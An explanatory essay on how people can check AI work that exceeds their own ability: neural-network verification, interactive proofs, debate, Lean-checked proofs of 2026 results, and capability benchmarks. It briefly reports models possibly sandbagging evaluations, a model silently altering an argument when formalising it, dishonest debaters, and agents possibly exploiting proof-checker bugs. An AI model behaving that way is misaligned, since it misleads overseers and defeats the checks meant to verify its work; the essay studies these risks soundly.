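Researchers compare programs for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The verifier has to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, or find an input for which it fails. A typical property is that the network's answer stays the same when the colour values of a particular picture change by up to 1/255.

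There are far too many such pictures to try, so the best verifiers calculate upper and lower limits for the numbers in each layer of the network. These limits are often too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of *x* − *x* separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the range of *x* in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Verifiers repeat this kind of splitting until they prove the property or run out of time.

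*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the programming agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The largest network had 138 million weights, but a network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers, which resemble language models in design, had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

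The results also show that faulty verifiers are a practical problem. One verifier gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 94, and the winner gave one. A valid counterexample settles a disagreement between verifiers, but if one wrongly reports a proof and no other verifier finds a counterexample, the mistake can go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, so a property that holds in exact arithmetic may fail in borderline cases when the network runs on a chip.

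Most of these properties have little to do with capability. A network that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly stable. Researchers can check for correctness as well as stability, but only on pictures that people have already labelled. One network in the competition classified 85 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. A verifier confirmed that 60 per cent were both correct and stable under small changes, and ran out of time on another 14 per cent. Nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a cat, so these checks do not guarantee that the network will recognise a cat in a new picture.

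Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved how accurately trained networks perform a whole task. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and pick the largest. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could try them all. They also studied how the networks worked to find shorter proofs. The networks gave more attention to larger numbers and copied the number that received the most attention. A shorter proof uses this explanation and assumes that everything the explanation leaves out harms performance as much as possible.

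| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 3.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2.1 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Gross and colleagues found that more accurate explanations led to stronger guarantees. But the worst-case assumptions add up from one part of a network to the next, even when the actual errors are small, and in a large network they could easily make the guarantee worthless. The task also has the advantages of a board game, since it has a finite number of possible inputs and everyone agrees on the right answer.

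For full-sized language models, the available guarantees are narrower. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the probability that a model's response to one prompt will pass an automatic check. Its program explores the possible responses, always continuing with the most probable unfinished one. If the responses explored so far include passes with a total probability of 62 per cent and failures with 25 per cent, the chance of passing must lie between 62 and 75 per cent, whatever the remaining responses contain. The paper applies the method to models with 4 to 70 billion weights, checking for insecure code, leaked private information and offensive language.

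In principle, the check could instead test whether the model solves a difficult problem. The guarantee would still cover only that prompt and would be only as good as the check. Long answers are also an obstacle because the probability is divided among so many possible answers. If no token is ever more than 90 per cent likely, any particular answer of 1,000 tokens has a probability below one in 10<sup>45</sup>, so exploring answers one at a time would hardly narrow the limits. A developer therefore cannot use this method to certify in advance that a model will prove hard theorems, although a proof assistant can check each proof the model produces.

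## How can people check answers they could not have found?

In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues found the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number, in a computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. Anyone with a computer can check their answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the factors. Even for a number as small as 8,051, finding the factors by trying one prime after another takes 23 divisions, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check works wherever the factors came from, so people can verify factors found by a program whose code nobody understands without proving anything about the program.

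A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the question's length. For example, 83 is a certificate for "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" For "Is there a round trip through these 50 cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?", the certificate is such a trip. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some questions in NP are far harder to answer than to check.

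A "no" can be much harder to support. There are about 3 × 10<sup>62</sup> round trips through fifty cities, and there is no obvious short way to show that all of them are too long. Many claims of superior ability also cover every possible case, such as the claim that a design is the best possible or that a chess move wins against every defence.

### Questioning a much stronger player

People can check some of these claims by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to them, and someone claims that one is red and the other green. The judge tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls behind their back, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the other person could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers in a row, the judge can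 be nearly certain that the balls differ, even though the judge still can't see the difference.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a judge who has little computing power but can make random choices. The judge must nearly always accept a true claim from an honest prover and nearly always reject a false one, whatever the prover does.

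The most useful technique is the sum-check, which Carsten Lund and colleagues introduced in 1990. It lets a judge check a sum with far too many terms to add up. Take the formula

*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *xy* + 2*yz* + 3*xz*

and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 12 over all eight ways of setting *x*, *y* and *z* to 0 or 1. The prover first adds over *y* and *z* only and sends what is left, a formula in *x*. The judge checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of *x*. The formula gives 58, so the prover now has to defend the claim that the sum over *y* and *z* is 58 when *x* is 7. They deal with *y* and *z* in the same way:

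| Prover sends | Judge checks | Judge picks | New total to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8*x* + 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 | *x* = 7 | 58 |
| 16*y* + 21 | 21 + 37 = 58 | *y* = 4 | 85 |
| 29*z* + 28 | 28 + 57 = 85 | *z* = 9 | 289 |

At the end no sum remains, and the judge works out *g*(7, 4, 9) = 28 + 72 + 189 = 289 without help.

A prover that falsely claims a total of 13 cannot send 8*x* + 2, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. If it sends 9*x* + 2 instead, the value at *x* = 7 is 65, but the true sum is 58, so the prover has to defend another false total. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the judge's 101 possible choices (here, 0) would turn the lie into a true claim. Unless the judge happens to pick such a number in some round, its own calculation at the end exposes the lie. Over three rounds, the chance that a lie goes undetected is at most 3 in 101, and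 choosing from a million numbers reduces it to at most 3 in a million.

Adding up eight terms directly is easier than following this procedure. But a formula with 50 variables has about 10<sup>15</sup> terms, and the judge needs only 50 rounds and one calculation at the end.

Adi Shamir used the technique in the same year to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions with interactive proofs that a judge can check in time limited by a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. It includes the question of who wins a board game whose number of moves is also limited in this way, because a program can go through the possible games one at a time and reuse the same memory. "White can win" means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move,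 and so on until the game ends. Shamir turned statements like this into arithmetic, roughly by using sums for "there is a move" and products for "for every reply", and then applied a version of the sum-check.

A judge who plays badly could therefore become almost certain that White wins from a given position, even if the prover is dishonest and far more capable. The method depends on the judge choosing numbers at random. If the prover could predict them, it could prepare false claims that pass the judge's checks at those numbers, and the method would work only for questions in NP.

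The theorem does not make this practical for chess. An honest prover has to calculate totals over the whole tree of possible games, which is far beyond any computer. A superb chess engine can't answer the judge's questions, because it finds good moves without examining most of the tree. The proof would also establish perfect play, which is much more than anyone needs to call an engine superhuman.

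### Checking a program one answer at a time

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied similar ideas to ordinary software in 1989. Their checker tests whether a program's output for one input is correct, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. It must nearly always accept if the program is correct on every input, and nearly always reject if the output being checked is wrong. Nobody needs to read the code, and the program may be wrong on other inputs.

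In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check the product of two tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product *C* of tables *A* and *B*, a checker picks a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about three million steps. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes 20 such tests at most about once in a million. Running all 20 takes less than a tenth of the work of multiplying the tables.

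The proof that IP = PSPACE extends program checking to some games. If every question in PSPACE can be rephrased as a question about some position in the game, a program that answers all such questions can serve as its own prover. The checker keeps asking it about other positions until a wrong answer contradicts another answer or fails a calculation that the checker can do alone. But many of these positions would never arise in play, so a strong but imperfect engine might be right about the original position and still fail the check.

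### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second AI system in place of the algebra. Two systems debate a question in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. If one claims that 1,024 invoices add up to a million dollars and the other disagrees, the first has to give a total for each half, and the second picks the half it disputes. After ten rounds of halving, the judge has to check only one invoice. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

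Optimal play can require a great deal of computation from the honest side. An honest debater defending a true claim about a game may need to know the right reply to every possible attack, because a dishonest opponent needs only one attack that it cannot answer. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that limits this burden. The honest debater needs only moderately more computation than it takes to work out the answer, even against an opponent with vastly more, and the judge inspects only a few steps. The method requires an answer that comes from a sequence of steps, each simple enough for the judge to check, which rules out a chess engine's evaluation that a quiet position slightly favours White.

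Beth Barnes and Christiano described another problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can present an argument so long that neither side can find the mistake, even if both know there is one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. An opponent who has to guess which step is false has a one in a thousand chance of being right. If the judge accepts whatever the opponent can't refute, the dishonest debater nearly always wins. But if the judge rejects all long arguments, honest debaters can't use them either.

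Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with a version in which the opponent gives a probability for each step and doesn't have to name a flaw. It works when the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The argument with 1,000 steps fails this condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the chance that all of them hold from 100 to 37 per cent, if the steps are independent. Debate therefore seems most promising for questions with short arguments or several independent lines of evidence. For a long chain of deductions, it is safer to have a program check every step.

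### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant can check a mathematical proof that people could not have found, provided the proof is written in a formal language. Until recently, writing one was slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

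One reason to want such checks is that, by one estimate Yampolskiy cites, at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. But people still need to do some checking when AI writes a formal proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about such a proof in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Does the formal statement match the one people care about? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Software can answer the second and third questions almost completely, but the first and fourth take more thought.

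Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the intended one. The theorem is that no positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for every higher power. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that every fluid of a certain kind flows smoothly forever, but writes down conditions that no fluid can satisfy. The formal statement is then true because it covers no cases, and a proof assistant will rightly accept a proof of it.

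Such mistakes are harder to rule out with some definitions than with others. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains over 100,000 definitions, which experts have checked carefully. But the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated of these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

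Formal code may also prove less than people assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that the code did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a special result from the paper.

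A formal proof of a theorem also does not show that a written proof of it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad argument for a true statement, that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the formula as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is wrong, as one can see by setting *x* to 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who trusted the written argument because "Lean checked it" would have accepted a false factorisation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but, as with Rice's theorem, people can still check a particular statement.

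Relying on Lean's small kernel to guard against bugs worked well for years. In 2026, however, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and in other programs that check Lean proofs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to, but he took the worry seriously enough to write con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Some trust is still needed, since the computer itself could fail, but much less than when relying on the unaided judgement of a few reviewers.

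### The results of 2026

Four results from the autumn of 2026 tested these methods on problems that people had failed to solve.

The earliest example was the proof by OpenAI's agents that a fluid can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that this can happen despite viscosity, in a fluid that starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth outside force, and has finite energy throughout. That settles one of the official forms of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. About 10,000 agents searched for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has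 Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The agents had a lot of help. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in some 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. The staff also used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Most of the strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build a singularity from an infinite cascade of layers, each of which behaves well alone. In their version the combined outside force was not smooth. The agents completed the remaining step by finding a cascade with a smooth force.

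Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof with the Lean version and found differences. For example, one estimate in the paper requires a function to have four more derivatives than the result, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, because the Lean proof derives the estimate differently. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But mathematicians who want to reuse an intermediate step from the paper still have to check it themselves.

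In October OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Their judgement mattered because the official problem leaves some choice about which axioms a quantum theory must satisfy, so a physicist or mathematician has to judge whether the formal statement is strong enough. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026), written for the committee, also says that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

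The Riemann hypothesis is an easier case for the checker because Mathlib already contained its statement in a single line of code. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all of them, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the work took months of repeated expert guidance and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

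Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the results of each check. An independently written checker accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled it, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers in different programming languages had also accepted a copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original could interfere. This is about as convincing as a check can be. It also shows how much easier it can be to check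 a proof than to find one, since this proof was checked in a day after more than 160 years of failed attempts to find one.

At the same time, people were checking another proof the older way, by reading it. On 20 November, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and according to Torres, an expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo's proof is far shorter than Alpöge's, but it was harder to check because the reader has to understand the argument.

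Checking Alpöge's proof showed mathematicians that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, but it may take them years to understand why. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results announced that day by how "digested" they were and puts this one last. The proof is long mostly because of the argument itself, not the translation into Lean. It has 17 million lines for 250,000 pages, or 68 lines a page, so its de Bruijn factor (the ratio of formal to human length, according to the blog Computational Complexity, 2026) is probably below 2.

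On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. Three papers support the security of some of these codes. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than exponential time. For example, when *n* is 1,024, *n* to the power log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 10<sup>30</sup>, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>308</sup>.

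A theorem about growth does not settle whether anyone can break a code of a particular size. A panel of cryptographers examined this question in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel concluded that the algorithm does not break the two main US standards, but it expected the attack to improve. The first claim depends on details of the standards, the second is a forecast, and Lean had checked neither.

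### From a correct answer to a capable solver

A correct proof shows that the theorem is true. It also shows that whoever produced it could do so once, with the time, money and help available. But to call a system superhuman at mathematics, we need to know how well it does on a whole class of problems.

Successes are a biased sample of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 20 famous problems. It has a 64 per cent chance of solving at least one, and the proof will look just as impressive as one from a model that solves nine out of ten. OpenAI tried its new model on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. These attempts used about 300 billion tokens in total, including 130 billion for the work on the fluid equations, so counting all of them more than doubles the number of tokens behind the success. Claude had also failed at the Riemann hypothesis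 before Alpöge's success with it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt published in August that did not prove the hypothesis but improved a longstanding result about how many zeros satisfy it. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, because an outsider can't estimate a success rate without knowing about failures.

Earlier human work also makes a solver look better than it is, much as a hint shortens the search for a hidden string. In Quanta Magazine, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the fluid problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. But other mathematicians could read their papers too, and by 2023 the two had produced a singularity with a force that was not smooth. Experts therefore had the same hint for about three years and did not finish the proof. This is a reasonable comparison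 between people and machines, and it favours the machines on this problem, although hardly any group of mathematicians has ever had several million dollars to spend on one week's work.

Other hints are harder to account for. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumour was actually about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. The rumour was itself a useful hint, because a research group will spend more on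 a problem it believes is within reach.

Credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also unclear. No person had managed it alone, but Alpöge, a number theorist, steered Claude for months, so the proof is evidence about the two of them working together. To find out how much Claude could have done with a less expert partner, or with none, someone would have to test it on comparable problems under those conditions.

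One success also doesn't show that the next will be easier. Sunehag contrasts grasp with "grind", which is success through a great deal of work, and a proof from 10,000 agents could have come from either. One sign of grasp would be solving related problems with much less computation. The day after OpenAI's release, someone posted a paper that used a language model to study the Lean proof and derive a further theorem from it. This suggests the proof contains something reusable, but the later work started from the finished answer, so it is weak evidence about the agents that found the proof.

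The European Mathematical Society (2026) called it a major problem that the model behind the fluid proof is internal to OpenAI. Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the proof, but only OpenAI can repeat the search for it and count how often that search succeeds.

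## What can tests show when a system outscores its examiners?

A system that passes a test can do the tasks under the test's conditions. A failure shows much less, because the system may have had too little time, the wrong tools or badly worded instructions. Models may also underperform on purpose. To check for this, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release, and the review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

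An agent's failures may also be bad luck. METR usually gives an agent six runs at each task. An agent that succeeds 39 per cent of the time will fail all six runs about 5 per cent of the time, so six failures do not rule out a fairly useful ability.

A score also depends on what counts as the system. A language model often runs inside a program that writes its prompts, checks its drafts and determines whether it tries again. Sunehag points out that when a test covers the whole arrangement, the program's work counts toward the resources used, but when it covers the model alone, the program's prompts count as outside help. Two laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model without either being wrong.

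A system slightly better than its examiners would probably answer all of a hundred questions they wrote correctly, and so would one that is far better. To tell the two apart, the examiners need harder questions or a scale that does not depend on their own ability.

### Ratings without a ceiling

Chess players have had such a scale since the physicist Arpad Elo developed one around 1960. It counts a win as one point and a draw as half, and predicts a player's average score from *d*, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

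expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

For a gap of 770 points, 10<sup>−770/400</sup> is about 0.012, so the stronger player's expected score is about 0.99 per game, or almost 99 points from 100 games. This is roughly the gap between the best human players, rated a little above 2,800, and the strongest engines, rated about 3,600. The comparison is loose because engines now earn their ratings mostly against one another.

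A match against a human champion would be a poor way to measure an engine this strong. If the gap were 900 points instead of 770, the engine would score only about half a point more in 100 games. The gap is easier to measure through intermediate opponents. Suppose that one engine scores 75 per cent against the champion, a second scores 75 per cent against the first, and so on up to a fourth. Each score corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, and over four steps these multiply to 81 to 1. This puts the fourth engine about 763 points above the champion, although the champion has never played the last three engines.

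This assumes that odds multiply along the chain, which can fail if a player has a particular weakness. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) mentions Go programs that play far above the human level but lose to simple strategies designed to beat them. A rating predicts results against the usual opponents, so it is good evidence of superhuman play in general but weaker evidence that nobody can find a way to beat the program.

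The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to language models, with benchmarks in place of opponents. The method, which Ho and colleagues described in 2025, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. It also gives each benchmark a number *a* for how sharply its scores rise as models improve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they did take. Older benchmarks can stay in the index after the best models have stopped improving on them. With an *a* of 0.1, for example, a five-point lead on the index makes little difference on an easy benchmark and a large one on a hard benchmark:

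| Model's index score | Expected score at difficulty 140 | Expected score at difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | 95% | 48% |
| 174 | 97% | 60% |

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points more than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record soon afterwards. Epoch AI had set the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the rate in Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra corresponds to slightly more than a doubling of training compute.

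The zero of the index's scale has no meaning, so a model scoring 174 is not 16 per cent more capable than one scoring 150. The score also does not place a model above or below any person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can combine many benchmarks because it is not tied to an outside unit, but that this also makes it harder to interpret. People could take the same benchmarks, but the curve would probably fit their scores badly, because the formula assumes that everyone finds the same benchmarks hard. A chemist, for example, may do well on hard chemistry questions and badly on easy law questions. The index is more useful for comparing models with one another and following changes over time, including any acceleration.

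### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's time horizon is measured in human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, so if those attempts take one hour and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In the simplest version, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and its odds halve with each doubling, it succeeds on 33 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon is half an hour.

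The agent may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The two hours is the time a skilled person new to the project would need, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon is weak evidence about performance on other work. A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third.

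Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain, especially for long tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the times for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite instead of measuring them. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for strong models. METR also left failed human attempts out of its averages. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were wrong by as much as one professional usually differs from another, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger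 professionals on the harder tasks, which might change the trend as well.

Equal ratios on the scale do not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

In 2026, stronger models reached the limit of what the suite could measure. The longest tasks are needed to find where an agent starts to fail, and if it rarely fails on them, the fitted success curve could start to drop at almost any task length. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) found that other reasonable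 curves lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. This may explain part of the widening gap between the two horizons that readers of *METR Time Horizons* had noticed. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR responded with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a month in about eight months, so METR will soon need longer tasks again. Longer tasks cost more to build and measure, since timing four people on a month-long task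 takes four months of skilled work.

The same thing has happened on a test suite for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did so well on it that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a range for the model's time horizon, from 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Even with better tasks, a time horizon would compare agents only with what experts can already do. A horizon of one week means that the agent succeeds half the time at tasks that an expert can do in a week. The agent may be faster or cheaper than any expert, but the horizon does not measure speed or cost. A task that no person has completed has no human time to compare against. For example, nobody knows how many hours an expert would have needed to find the proof that OpenAI's agents found for the fluid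 equations.

Comparing agents with people's success rates instead of their times causes a different problem, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If an agent's success rate falls no faster than theirs, the two curves may cross only at an implausibly long task length, or never. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports one such result, equal to more than 800,000 years. This result shows only that the agent and the people had similar curves over the lengths tested.

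### Better than which experts?

A direct comparison avoids these conversions by giving people and models the same tasks and resources. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) did this for one part of AI research, the choice of experiments. In each of eight open-ended tasks, a human or model designed an experiment, a coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the human or model then decided what to try next. Everyone used the same coding agent, so programming skill made little difference. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a type of AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

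Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, matched the baseline score with 2.3 times less experimental compute. If the best expert reached a score after 40 hours of computation, Opus 5.5 would typically reach it after about 17. Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

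This is probably the best published evidence of superhuman skill at a part of research that feeds back into AI itself. The evidence has limits, though. The 95 per cent interval for the advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and eight tasks are a small sample of AI research. The best of about three recruited experts may also be well below the best in the world. The people and models were given their research problems, so the result doesn't show how well they choose which problems to work on.

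The measure of success also affects how fast progress looks. The best models' advantage in compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Performance measured by final score kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores flatten out during an attempt. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 17 hours and 62 after 40. A model that scores 62 after 17 hours is about 2.4 times as efficient as the expert but leads by only two points at 17 hours. Efficiency is the more useful measure for a laboratory that is short of chips, while the final score is more useful to anyone who mainly wants to know how good the solution is.

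Models do less well at judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear preferences, and estimated that human researchers would agree with these preferences about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

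The gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But this kind of test can't show that a model is better than the researchers, because their preferences are the answer key. A model would lose a mark for favoring a promising proposal that they had all dismissed. Showing that the model was right would require following up the proposals to see which ones worked.

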